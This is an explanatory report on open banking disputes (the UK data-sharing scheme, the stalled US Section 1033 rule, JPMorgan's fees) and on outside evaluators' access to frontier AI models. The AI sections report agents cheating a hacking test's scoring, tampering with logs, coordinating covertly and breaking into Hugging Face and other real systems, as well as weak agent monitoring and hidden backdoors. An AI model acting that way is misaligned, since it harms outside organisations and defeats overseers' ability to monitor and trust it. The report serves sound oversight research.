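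More direct evidence of competition comes from lending to small British businesses, although it concerns a separate scheme, Commercial Credit Data Sharing. The scheme required nine large banks to share business customers' data with other lenders if the customer agreed, and it covered only businesses with annual sales below £25 million. Babina and colleagues compared businesses on either side of this threshold, from 2014 to 2016 and from 2017 to 2019.

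After the scheme began, a business below the threshold was 1.36 percentage points more likely to borrow from a new lender in a given year than it would otherwise have been, an increase of about a quarter on the average rate of 5.3%. The increase occurred among customers of the banks that had to share data, and was clearest in borrowing from non-bank lenders. Businesses that started borrowing from these lenders also spent less on interest. This is good evidence that access to bank data can help competitors win business, but the scheme shared a defined set of credit data between lenders, which is simpler than opening accounts to any authorised app.

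The benefits went mainly to businesses that already had a lender. Babina and colleagues found no effect on businesses that had not borrowed before. Their explanation is that data sharing helps most when the data are favourable, because a good payment record makes a business attractive both to its own bank and to a new lender. A business with a poor record gains little from sharing it, but if it refuses, lenders may assume that it has something to hide.

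## Why did the US open banking rule stall?

No bank has had to comply with the 2024 US rule. Banks sued on the day the CFPB finalised it. The CFPB turned against its own rule after Donald Trump returned to the presidency, and in October 2025 a federal judge barred the agency from enforcing it. Meanwhile, JPMorgan Chase, the largest US bank, began charging for access that the rule would have made free. As of early December 2026, the CFPB still could not enforce the rule and had neither repealed nor replaced it.

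### A short clause and a late rule

Congress passed Section 1033 in 2010. Subject to CFPB rules, it requires a bank to "make available to a consumer, upon request, information" that the bank controls or holds about the products it has provided to that consumer. The act defines "consumer" as an individual or an "agent, trustee, or representative" acting for one.

Congress mentioned neither apps nor fees in the statute. The CFPB's *Personal Financial Data Rights Reconsideration* (2025) calls the text "quite sparse" and says it leaves open questions including who may act for the consumer and who should bear the costs. The only reference to the section in the legislative history is a comment in a Senate report that it gives consumers access to their own financial information, according to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Kentucky's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025).

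In 2018, during Trump's first term, the Treasury recommended reading "consumer" to include apps and aggregators that a customer has authorised. The CFPB adopted that reading in its rule of 22 October 2024. Forcht Bank, a community bank in Kentucky, sued the same day, together with the state's bankers' association and the Bank Policy Institute, which represents large banks. FDATA (2025), a trade group for aggregators and other fintech firms, later reminded the CFPB of the Treasury's recommendation.

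The largest US banks had until 1 April 2026 to comply, more than 17 months after the rule was final. The nine banks covered by the UK's mandate had about 11 months. The longer US timetable gave a new administration more than a year to reconsider the rule before any bank had to comply with it.

### JPMorgan's price list

The CFPB's new leaders asked for time to review the rule, and the court moved the first deadline to 30 June 2026. In May 2025 the court let the Financial Technology Association (FTA), which represents fintech companies, join the case to defend the rule. Soon afterwards the CFPB told the court that the rule was unlawful and asked the judge to set it aside, which left the FTA as the rule's only defender.

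In July, JPMorgan sent price sheets to data aggregators. Bloomberg Government's *JPMorgan Tells Fintechs to Pay Up for Customer Data Access* (2025) reported that the fees would total hundreds of millions of dollars, with higher prices for companies that handle payments. One source said a fee could exceed a company's revenue from a transaction by as much as 1,000%.

The ban on fees did not yet bind any bank, and the CFPB had just asked a court to remove it. Bloomberg Government's *JPMorgan-Plaid Data Fee Deal Shifts Open Banking Battlefield* concludes that this request gave JPMorgan an opportunity to introduce its charges.

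FDATA's executive director called the fees an "arbitrary and punitive tax". Estimates of what they would cost were high but loosely sourced. The Consumer Federation of America (2025) cites a report that JPMorgan's fees alone would equal 75% of one aggregator's annual revenue. EMARKETER's *How JPMorgan's 'open banking' fees are playing out* repeats speculation by CNBC that Plaid, the largest aggregator, might pay up to $300 million a year.

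Fintech and cryptocurrency companies took their complaint to the White House. Payments Dive reports that ten trade associations wrote to Trump, followed by the chief executives of about 80 companies. Bloomberg Government's *CFPB Likely to Take Quicker Route in Revising Open Banking Rule* (2025) reports that objections from cryptocurrency backers, including Donald Trump Jr. and the White House adviser David Sacks, forced the CFPB to change course again.

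Less than a year after issuing the rule, the CFPB had called it unlawful and decided to rewrite it. On 29 July it asked the court to pause the case while it wrote the new rule. It published 36 questions for comment on 22 August, and PYMNTS's *14,000 Open Banking Rule Comments Show Deep Divides Over Privacy* reports 13,979 replies.

### Is an app a "consumer"?

The CFPB said it planned to extend the old deadlines but left them in place, so the banks asked the court to block them. Judge Danny Reeves did so on 29 October 2025.

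The main legal question was whether a commercial app can be a customer's "representative". The banks argued that Section 1033 entitles only individuals to the data, or at most also people with a fiduciary duty (a legal duty to put the customer's interests first), which a commercial app does not have. The FTA replied that a representative is ordinarily anyone who acts on another's behalf. It also noted that Section 1033 requires the CFPB to promote standard formats, including machine-readable files, which suggests that Congress expected software companies to receive the data. This is reasonable evidence, although customers can also open such files themselves in a spreadsheet.

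Reeves thought the banks would probably win. He relied on the old interpretive principle that a word takes its meaning from the words around it. Agents and trustees both have fiduciary duties, so he reasoned that a representative should too.

Under this reading, every representative is a fiduciary, which makes it hard to say how a representative differs from an agent. The CFPB touched on this problem in its August questions. FDATA adds that elsewhere in Dodd-Frank, Congress wrote "legal representative" when it meant a narrower group. Reeves does not discuss that difference in wording in the opinion.

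He also found merit in two narrower complaints. The CFPB had not assessed the combined security risk of several provisions, including the duty to share details that can be used to start a payment and the decision not to ban screen scraping. It had also set the deadlines before private standards bodies had written the standards that banks could use to show compliance.

The ruling was a preliminary injunction, so Reeves predicted who would win but did not decide the case. The CFPB's change of position made the injunction easier to obtain. A court normally asks whether the party seeking an injunction would otherwise suffer irreparable harm. Banks generally cannot recover compliance costs from the federal government, and Reeves thought it unreasonable to make them spend money on a rule that the agency had called unlawful and was replacing. His order bars enforcement until the CFPB finishes its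 reconsideration, which has no deadline.

### Could the CFPB ban fees?

Section 1033 does not mention fees, and both sides based their case on that omission. The banks argued that the CFPB needed clear permission from Congress before it could make them run an expensive service for other companies without payment. The FTA argued that a duty to "make available" data on request does not allow a charge. It also defended the ban on fees as practical, because the CFPB had asked for a workable definition of a reasonable fee and nobody had offered one.

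The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Kentucky described these arguments but did not rule on them separately, so it is still unsettled whether the CFPB can ban or cap fees. The Consumer Federation argues that Congress gave the agency no power to set prices, so a rule that allowed a specified fee would invite new lawsuits. But this argument could also hurt the federation's own side, because a ban on fees sets the price at zero.

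### Private contracts fill the gap

In September 2025 Plaid agreed to pay JPMorgan for customer data. Bloomberg Government's *Plaid to Pay JPMorgan for Customer Data Amid Industry Feud* (2025) reports that both companies confirmed the fees but not the amount. EMARKETER later reported that JPMorgan's contracts with Plaid, Yodlee, Morningstar and Akoya covered more than 95% of requests to its systems. By April 2026 the bank had agreements covering all the aggregator traffic on its APIs, according to American Banker's *On the day of a would-be deadline, open banking is in flux* (2026).

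The aggregators reportedly negotiated the prices down, and a rough calculation suggests the cut was large. JPMorgan Chase's *Open banking should be built on trust* puts the average charge at a quarter of a cent per data request. The bank has reported receiving 1.89 billion requests in one month. At that price, those requests would cost about $4.7 million, or $57 million over a year, compared with the hundreds of millions in the first price sheets. The volume may have changed, and outsiders cannot check the average against the contracts.

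Other banks signed agreements too. Truist, a large regional bank, announced one with Plaid in March 2026 that moved its customers from shared passwords to an API. By the original deadline of 1 April 2026, many large banks had therefore built the interfaces that the rule would have required. Others paused their plans until they knew what the new rule would contain.

Contracts did not settle every dispute. Wells Fargo and PNC told the aggregator Trustly to stop screen scraping and connect through Akoya, their data-sharing vendor. As of April 2026, Trustly was still scraping Wells Fargo's customer data. Under the 2024 rule, a regulator could have checked whether the banks' interfaces met the required response rate and whether Trustly collected only the data it needed. Without the rule, the companies had to negotiate, go to court or tolerate the situation.

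### Who should pay for the interface?

JPMorgan argues that it should be able to charge fees because it has spent an estimated hundreds of millions of dollars on data sharing, while aggregators get the data for free and sell it to apps. Aggregators also make far more requests than customers do. According to an internal JPMorgan memo quoted in Advisor Perspectives' *In JPMorgan's Data Deal With Plaid, the Giants Cement Their Position* (2025), aggregators pulled data several times a day even when customers were not using the app, "massively taxing our systems".

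Banks add that open access increases the risk of fraud and could leave them liable for the losses. Customers also may not know how much they are sharing. JPMorgan cites a survey by The Clearing House, a payments company owned by large banks, in which 78% of financial app users did not know that aggregators may keep collecting data after a user closes or deletes an app.

The Consumer Federation partly agrees, acknowledging that aggregators may make as many as 20 requests a day for one account, often for their own purposes. But it argues that the 2024 rule's limits on collecting data already dealt with this, and that most of a bank's cost comes from setting up a connection, while later requests cost almost nothing. If the CFPB allows fees, the federation wants them capped at the cost of each extra request, because a bank that profits from every request would want apps to take more data than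 customers need.

A price per request also gives aggregators a reason to make fewer requests. But a fee that covers only the tiny cost of one more request would not pay for building the interface, and a higher fee might keep small companies out. *Open banking requires low or no cost access to customer data*, an opinion article in American Banker, compares an app that needs data from many banks to a traveller crossing a chain of toll bridges, for whom the total may be too much even if each toll is modest.

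Bilateral deals also favour companies with bargaining power. Aggregators cannot do without a bank as large as JPMorgan, but a small bank may not be able to demand any payment. The Consumer Federation worries that some apps might then charge customers different prices depending on where they bank, or stop serving customers of the banks that charge aggregators the most.

JPMorgan's higher prices for payment companies are harder to justify by the cost of answering requests. Payments carry more fraud risk, which could explain some of the difference. But the Congressional Research Service suggests that JPMorgan may have wanted to discourage payments directly from bank accounts, which compete with its profitable card business.

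In response to its critics, JPMorgan reports that the number of apps connected through its secure channels rose by 80% after it introduced the agreements, to more than 20,000, serving 25 million customers. This is decent evidence that the negotiated fees did not immediately cut off access. It is weaker evidence about fees in general, because JPMorgan set these prices under political pressure and with a new rule pending. Some of the apps may also have switched from screen scraping rather than being new to the market.

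### The rewrite in 2026

In November 2025, Bloomberg Government's sources expected the new rule within weeks. They said it would let banks charge only enough to recover the cost of sharing data, and would not require apps to be fiduciaries. The CFPB also considered issuing the rule without waiting for further public comment, partly because it expected to run out of money in early 2026. It later returned to the ordinary, slower procedure, according to Cooley's *Reports Suggest CFPB Plans Full Notice-and-Comment Rulemaking for Open Banking Rewrite*.

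By June 2026 the CFPB was reportedly considering a different arrangement, in which banks would answer a certain number of requests for free and could charge for the rest (PYMNTS, *CFPB Open Banking Rewrite Could Put Data-Access Fees at Center*). Nine trade groups attacked the idea as "data rationing" in a July letter (American Fintech Council, *Joint Trade Acting Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) Director Russell Vought*, 2026). They also alleged that large banks were already throttling access, but gave no examples.

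The CFPB sent its proposal to the White House for review in August 2026. Such reviews normally take no more than 90 days, though officials can extend them, according to Consumer Finance Monitor. By early December, that period had passed with no sign of a published proposal. Once the CFPB publishes one, it still has to collect comments and write a final rule. The agency's leadership was also changing. In mid-July, *CFPB's Vought testifies for the first time before leaving* (Williams, 2026) reported that the acting director had three weeks left in the post.

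A final rule may not end the dispute. Berry (2026), in *CFPB's open-banking plan likely to ignite new legal battle*, reports that experts expect either banks or fintechs to sue, depending on how the rule treats fees. If the rule lets ordinary apps request data, it will also depend on the word "representative", which Reeves read narrowly. Banks might not challenge the rule on that point if they get the fees they want, but they still could.

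Congress could have prevented much of this by stating in Section 1033 that customers may send their data to any company they authorise, and by specifying whether banks may charge for it. The banks would have lost their two broadest legal arguments, and a new CFPB director could not have reversed either point without Congress. JPMorgan would also have had less room to set its own prices while the agency reconsidered. The EU put third parties' access in PSD2 itself, so no national regulator could withdraw it on its own. But legislation does not settle everything, as the Court of Justice showed when it narrowed the meaning of "payment account". A clearer Section 1033 also would not have answered the complaints about security and deadlines, which concerned how the CFPB had done its work.

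## What access do outside evaluators and researchers get now?

Outsiders get access to frontier models by negotiating with the developer, much as US aggregators negotiate with banks for data in the absence of an enforceable rule. The developer chooses the evaluator and decides what it may see, for how long and, often, what it may publish. Some laws and codes now call for outside evaluation, but they leave many of these terms open. The best terms improved greatly during 2026, and by October six METR employees had nearly the same access at Anthropic as its own staff. Few other organisations have similar access, and independent researchers usually still work from an ordinary customer account.

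### Who gets access, and who decides

Government institutes have had unusually deep access to safeguards. Charnock and colleagues report that OpenAI and Anthropic gave the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and its US counterpart, CAISI, several versions of the filters that block dangerous exchanges, along with details of the filters' design and known weaknesses.

AISI has also tested Anthropic's Mythos 5 with its cybersecurity safeguards switched off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond the scope of the test in 9 of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations. AISI had deliberately given the model internet access, as was its standard practice at the time. AISI published its own report on the incident in August, although the findings were awkward for both Anthropic and AISI.

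Private evaluators depend on agreements with each developer for access. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR assess the risks from AI agents working inside the companies. In October, Anthropic went further and announced "employee-like access" for METR in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), which also named SecureBio, a specialist in biological risks, and the consultancy Accenture as evaluators. Anthropic wants evaluators to be expert in testing frontier models, hold no equity in the company and not depend on it financially.

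The METR team works in Anthropic's offices on company equipment. Anthropic cannot veto its conclusions, as Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, but it can still require METR to redact some sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). The same article relays a caution from Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access. If METR bases a conclusion on interviews and internal charts, a second team without the same access cannot check it. (Hugging Face is itself in early talks with Anthropic about becoming an evaluator.)

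Anthropic has also signed a White House accord in which developers pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. The pledge, as Anthropic describes it, does not require developers to accept every qualified applicant. PSD2, by contrast, required banks to serve any licensed third party the customer chose.

Academics can apply to company programmes, which typically offer free credits for the API that paying customers use. The credits make research cheaper but give academics no extra information about the model. Longpre and colleagues argued in 2024 that such programmes were underfunded, reached too narrow a group of researchers and were not independent of the companies' interests.

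### Three dimensions and three levels

A company's announcement that an evaluator had "early access" could mean a week of queries or a month with full test transcripts. In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues proposed a common vocabulary for describing such access, based on public evaluation reports, existing standards and discussions with experts. They separate three dimensions: access to the model, information about the model, and time.

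Model access ranges from none before release, through black-box and grey-box access, to white-box access. The time allowed for testing ranges from none before release to more than 20 business days. A developer can also disclose information about its training data, how it deploys the model, its internal test results and its safeguards, each in minimal, substantial or comprehensive detail. For internal tests, minimal disclosure might be a yes-or-no statement of whether an evaluator's findings match the company's own. Substantial disclosure would add the methods, sample sizes and margins of error, and comprehensive disclosure would include full reports and transcripts.

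Charnock and colleagues then combine the dimensions into three access levels:

| | AL1 | AL2 adds | AL3 adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Model** | Queries, raw reasoning, versions from different stages of training, a helpful-only version, and filters on or off | Fine-tuning on the evaluator's data, control over how the model picks its words, output probabilities and filter responses | Activations, gradients, fine-tuning with a custom objective, and full access to the filters |
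| **Training data** | Topics included and excluded, and the model's intended behaviour | Nothing | A detailed breakdown of the data and how the developer selected it |
| **Deployment** | The developer's standing instructions to the model, and the tools it can use | Tool configurations and settings | The design of the software that lets the model work as an agent |
| **Internal tests** | Statements about the results | Detailed methods | Full reports and transcripts |
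| **Safeguards** | A list, with performance figures and the design of the filters | Nothing | Filter thresholds, safety training data and rules on staff access |
| **Time** | At least 20 business days | Nothing | More than 20 business days |
| **Possible use** | Minor updates and lower-risk models | Large gains in capability | Step changes in capability, or release decisions that depend on the results |

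The levels correspond to three standards of "appropriate" access in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Charnock and colleagues consider AL1 the minimum and AL2 clearly feasible for developers. They found no case of outside evaluators using white-box access to test a closed model, but they relied on public information and may have missed private arrangements.

Even AL1, which requires at least four working weeks, gives evaluators more time than some developers have allowed. Outside evaluators had about a week with Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. In a week, an evaluator can run existing tests and find obvious weaknesses, but usually cannot design new tests, adapt old ones or repeat those that failed.

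Apollo Research, one of the evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4.5, was concerned that the model's low rate of deception might be partly due to its awareness of being tested. Full transcripts of Anthropic's own tests might have helped settle this, but Apollo would have needed time to read them.

More of one kind of access can partly make up for less of another. An evaluator who can read output probabilities needs fewer repeated queries, so they can run more tests in the same week. However, extra information may not make up for limited access to the model when the fault is a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the model receives a particular trigger. An evaluator's queries may never include that trigger, and Charnock and colleagues argue that a backdoor would be very hard to find with black-box access even if the evaluator had the entire training dataset.

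### Does deeper access change the findings?

Experiments give the most direct evidence. In Apollo's test of OpenAI's o3, described earlier, removing passages where the model noted that it might be in a test nearly doubled its rate of covert actions. Charnock and colleagues also cite studies of models with public weights in which attacks on the models' internals exposed dangerous behaviour that prompts had missed. These experiments show that deeper methods can find more, but they don't measure how often a leading closed model would pass a black-box evaluation and fail a deeper one.

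Real evaluations have no control group, though some involve more recent models. In one case, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of its cybersecurity tests in July 2026 and found three incidents in which Claude had broken into real outside systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that, while assembling transcripts for METR in August, staff noticed a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident from January. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review 9.2 million of them more closely, and found no other cases as serious. Anthropic's staff found the fourth incident themselves, but they noticed the gap in their search because they had to prepare records for METR.

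Outsiders have also tested the systems that monitor AI agents inside the companies. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) describes three weeks of tests at OpenAI by one employee of METR and one of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. The two testers could read OpenAI's internal code, documents and monitor settings, and they interviewed about a dozen staff. They found several new vulnerabilities. They also asked how much of the agents' activity the monitors covered, a question that nobody could answer by querying a model.

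Their 61-page report went to OpenAI's researchers and security staff, so the public cannot judge how serious the vulnerabilities were. According to ai.rud.is (2026), a commentary on Anthropic's August risk report, a METR employee had done similar work at Anthropic in February and March and also found new vulnerabilities, some of which the company has since fixed.

In late 2026, METR carried out its most ambitious assessment so far, studying how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) gives the main terms. For eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October, METR saw test scores for unreleased models and internal training measurements, and could ask researchers to explain them. Anthropic could refuse individual requests, but METR still got more than it had expected.

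The private data were less reassuring than the public report. In August, Anthropic publicly described the speed-up from AI as significant but smaller than twofold. The private version of the report put the central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The public statement was accurate, but a reader could easily have assumed that the speed-up was further below two.

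With this deeper access, METR agreed with Anthropic about the danger but was less sure about the warning threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that the company's July models posed a low catastrophic risk but had plausibly crossed its early warning threshold by then. METR might have suspected this from public evidence alone, so the case doesn't show how much difference the access made.

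The assessment also doesn't fit the access levels well. METR had more time than AL3 suggests and data that few outsiders have seen, but it neither requested nor received hands-on use of the unreleased models, which even AL1 would have included.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic let METR publish its highest-level conclusions but redacted most of the evidence it had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential details that might help competing developers move faster. This is plausible, since the assessment was about how to develop AI faster. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers can at least see what kind of evidence is missing.

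### METR's October review of Anthropic's risk report

METR reviewed another part of the August risk report on older and narrower terms. In that part, Anthropic argued that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting against the company's intentions. METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied solely on the internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but it redacted nothing, and its feedback did not change the reviewers' conclusions.

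The public version left out some details of the monitoring that were in the internal version. According to a summary on ai.rud.is, Anthropic disclosed publicly that roughly half of the text agents processed reached the main monitor at some point, and that a second stage selected about 50 cases a week for researchers to read. It also disclosed that the monitoring did not cover all use of agents and was simple to disable. Anthropic withheld the specific weaknesses to keep them out of search indexes and training data, where attackers or future models might find them.

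After reading nonpublic examples, Jurkovic and colleagues thought the monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. They still guessed that the overall risk was low, because they had relied more on the limits of the models' capabilities than on the safeguards. A more capable future model would weaken that argument and make the quality of the monitoring much more important.

Jurkovic and colleagues called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were also not confident that METR's own methods would detect a higher risk. Since they had only the report, they could not attack the monitors or search the logs for incidents Anthropic had missed.

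METR sometimes had more access in earlier reviews. For a March 2026 review of the sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) received five passages that Anthropic had redacted from the public report and answers to more than two dozen questions. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared internal documents and let METR interview staff.

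Anthropic's control over publication has not kept criticism out of METR's reviews. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), which covers the report's February edition, found that the company had not adequately supported its conclusion, and METR published that finding. However, a veto may affect what an evaluator chooses to write, and the public might never learn of a review that a developer blocked. Removing the veto in October was therefore an improvement, even though Anthropic had not used it against the misalignment review.

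### METR's August investigation at OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test called ExploitGym broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to examine the agents' behaviour. beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which reproduces the opening of their report, names three investigators who spent a total of six days working at OpenAI. OpenAI had planned for two days but invited them back twice when the first set of data was inadequate. METR took no payment, but OpenAI supplied computing worth about $400,000 at its API prices.

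Access to the agents' reasoning and messages let the investigators find things that nobody could have found by testing a public model. Greenblatt (2026), one of the three investigators, summarises the findings in a post with the same title. Within four hours, the agents had worked out a way to cheat on every task in the test. They then spent days trying to make the scoring system accept their cheats, and tried to tamper with logs.

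About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated used an unsanctioned message board. noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* adds that they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and that 700 of them joined the attack. Their main motive seems to have been finding out how the scoring worked.

OpenAI limited METR and Redwood's investigation to events between 7 and 13 July (Fortune, 2026). It excluded earlier incidents during training, a later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure, and the company's investigation and planned fixes. METR and Redwood could therefore describe what the agents did that week, but could not assess whether it was part of a longer pattern or whether OpenAI's fixes would prevent a repeat.

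The investigators also could not query the model most responsible. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes it as an internal research prototype that the company never intended to release. After the incident, OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the model and closed it to research, and told the investigators that its own researchers could not use it either. The investigators could not change one instruction, rerun the prototype and see whether it still attacked. A parity rule would not have helped, because OpenAI's staff had no access either. OpenAI understandably locked away a model that had just helped attack another company, but this also ruled out the experiments that might have explained why the model did so.

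The investigators had many logs and little time, so they relied heavily on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models, including one that had played a minor part in the incident, to read them. In one case, the model reading the logs failed to make clear that an agent had acted maliciously and deceptively. A second model then suggested that the first had overstated the problem. The investigators found no specific evidence that either model had done this on purpose.

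The logs were not fully reliable; noze reports that 7% of the transcripts examined were spoofed. A right to see logs is therefore less useful if the evaluator has no separate record to check them against.

OpenAI could redact the report before publication, but METR stated that, apart from cases noted in the report, the company had removed nothing important to the conclusions. The narrow scope probably limited what the public learned more than the redactions did.

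### Practical limits on access

Since Bucknall and Trager interviewed researchers about their needs in 2023, a few evaluators have gained access to raw reasoning, internal records and staff. Independent researchers have gained less, and face several limits that resemble the obstacles banks created for third parties:

| Limit | Nearest equivalent in banking | Usual justification |
|---|---|---|
| **Rate limits** | Caps on data requests | Preventing abuse and sharing computing capacity |
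| **Short testing windows** | Too little time to test a changed interface | Release dates and staff time |
| **Publication approval** | None | Security and trade secrets |
| **Hidden reasoning** | Missing data fields or vague error messages | Competition, user experience and monitoring |
| **Terms that forbid attacks on safeguards** | Access that depends on a contract | Preventing misuse |
| **Withdrawn model versions** | Switching off an old interface too early | The cost of running old models, or safety |

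Rate limits make rare failures harder to find, especially when access windows are short. If a model fails dangerously once in 10,000 attempts and an evaluator may send 1,000 queries a day, the evaluator has about a 50% chance of seeing at least one failure in a week (1 − 0.9999⁷⁰⁰⁰) and about a 94% chance in four weeks. With a limit of 30,000 queries a day, the chance would reach 95% in a single day. Raising the limit for a known evaluator uses some of the developer's computing capacity, but poses less risk of abuse than raising it for everyone.

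Charnock and colleagues point out that a longer window occupies staff and can delay a release, and that the model may change so much in its last month that the evaluator tests something different from the final product. Banks had a similar complaint about supporting outsiders while still building their systems. A developer could reduce the problem by letting the evaluator prepare on an early version and then repeat the most important tests on the final one.

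Companies have the strongest reasons to restrict publication when a finding would help someone bypass a safeguard. Their reasons are weaker for general conclusions about risk, which Anthropic let METR publish. Readers have some protection against selective editing when an evaluator can disclose how much a redaction matters, as METR can.

Hidden reasoning affects independent researchers more than evaluators under contract. When OpenAI launched its first reasoning model, o1, in 2024, it didn't show users the raw chain of thought, citing user experience, competitive advantage and the option of monitoring that reasoning. Competitors could also use raw reasoning to train their own models. But a researcher who sees only a summary may not be able to tell whether the model couldn't answer a dangerous question or decided not to. Developers have since shown raw reasoning to some evaluators, which suggests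 they can protect it by choosing who sees it and setting conditions, without withholding it from everyone.

Developers' terms of service typically forbid customers from bypassing safeguards. Companies find it hard to tell research from misuse, but the researcher bears most of the risk of a mistake. Anthropic and OpenAI have run bounty programmes that pay outsiders to break particular safeguards. Participants have permission to attack only the targets the company chooses, so someone investigating an unexpected problem may not be covered.

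Withdrawing a model makes published results about it harder to check. If one researcher reports a fault and the developer retires the model two months later, a second researcher cannot repeat the test, and the developer can reasonably reply that the finding concerns an old product. Anthropic said in 2025 that the cost of keeping models available rises roughly in proportion to the number it serves, and promised to preserve the weights of those it had publicly released. This keeps later tests possible, but researchers still need the company to run the model.

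## What do laws and bills say about outside access?

As of early December 2026, outsiders have few legal ways to insist on access to frontier AI models. METR's staff can work inside Anthropic because Anthropic invited them. The EU AI Act lets the European Commission demand access to a frontier model, and a separate EU law lets approved researchers get data from large online platforms. Illinois requires an annual audit, while California and New York mainly require developers to publish documents. The two US proposals that go furthest, the federal FRONTIER Act and a Massachusetts Senate provision, are still bills and will lapse in early January unless legislators pass them first.

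| | EU AI Act | EU Digital Services Act, Article 40 | FRONTIER Act (US bill) | Massachusetts Senate provision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Status** | In force; enforcement began on 2 August 2026 | In force | In House committees | Passed the Senate; the House has not agreed |
| **Who must open up** | Providers of general-purpose AI models | Platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly EU users | Developers above compute, revenue and spending thresholds | Developers above compute and revenue thresholds |
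| **To whom** | The Commission and experts it appoints | Researchers, whom a regulator vets if the data are not public | Auditors and, at the largest developers, licensed verification organisations | Auditors and evaluators the developer hires |
| **To what** | Documents, information and the model | Data for studying risks to society | Records, staff, systems and other "reasonably necessary" information | "Reasonably necessary" materials and the most capable frontier models |
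| **How to judge quality** | The Commission decides whether it has enough | The regulator specifies the data and the means of access | The outside assessor reports limits on its access | No test |
| **Maximum penalty** | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | 6% of worldwide turnover | $1 million per violation per day | $1 million, then $3 million, but refusing access is not on the list of violations |

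### The EU AI Act gives access to the regulator

The AI Act gives the Commission three main powers over providers of general-purpose models, and Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that they escalate. Under Article 91, the Commission can request documents and information. If these are not enough to determine whether the provider is complying, or if the Commission wants to investigate a serious risk, it can evaluate the model under Article 92. Under Article 93, it can require the provider to reduce a risk or withdraw the model.

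To evaluate a model, the Commission can request access through an API or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". This phrase could cover weights, logs and fine-tuning, although the article does not mention them. The Commission may also appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation. An organisation like Apollo Research could therefore examine a model without the developer's agreement, but only if the Commission chose it, and only to answer the Commission's questions.

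Article 101 sets the fines. ComplianceHub, a compliance website, lists failure to give access for an evaluation as a separate ground for a fine. A developer that refused access could therefore be fined even if its model turned out to be safe.

Before enforcement began, the European Commission said its AI Office would keep relying on "technical compliance dialogues", which are informal exchanges with providers, and would use these formal powers where the dialogues were not enough.

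Dialogues are quicker than formal proceedings, and a developer may share more if it does not expect a fine. But outsiders cannot easily tell what a developer handed over or refused. European banking regulators could also start gently, and some obstacles persisted for years.

Independent researchers have a small role in enforcing the AI Act. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* describes a tool for reporting alleged infringements and a scientific panel of 60 independent experts. The panel can alert the AI Office to a serious risk, which may lead to an evaluation. Researchers who report a fault do not gain a right to examine the model further.

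### The EU code leaves "appropriate" undefined

The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, explains how developers can meet their duties under the AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, and Meta refused. The code's safety chapter asks signatories to have independent evaluators test their riskiest models before release, with exceptions such as when a developer has searched for a qualified evaluator and found none.

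The code mentions deep forms of access, including activations and gradients, but calls for them only "as appropriate" and does not define the phrase. A developer could argue that a helpful-only version is appropriate for a biological weapons test, while the evaluator thinks it also needs to fine-tune the model. Charnock and colleagues proposed the AL1 to AL3 levels to try to settle such arguments in advance. For now, the AI Office has to decide what "as appropriate" requires. If it does so in private dialogues, other evaluators may never learn what it decided.

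The code is more specific about models already on the market. Signatories should give an "adequate number" of outside evaluators free access to the most capable version, its chains of thought, and the version with the fewest safeguards. They should also publish their selection criteria and not retaliate against evaluators who follow certain rules, such as reporting vulnerabilities responsibly. These provisions would help independent researchers more than anything in the US bills. However, signatories still select the evaluators and could argue that three is an adequate number.

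### Article 40 lets a regulator choose the researchers

The nearest existing mandate for independent researchers is Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), which governs online platforms. It provides two kinds of access. Researchers who meet certain conditions can get data that is already public, such as posts and view counts, directly from the platform. To get data that is not public, they need approval from a national regulator called a Digital Services Coordinator:

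1. The researcher applies for specific data, to study a risk to society such as election manipulation or harm to children, or the platform's measures against it.
2. The coordinator in the country where the platform is based (often Ireland) checks the application. The applicant must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose the study's funding, be able to protect the data, and promise to publish the results for free.
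3. If the applicant qualifies, the coordinator sends the platform a request that specifies the data and how to provide it.
4. The platform has 15 days to ask for changes. It can do so only if it does not have the data, or if access would create significant risks to security or confidential information. It must propose an alternative.
5. The coordinator decides within another 15 days.

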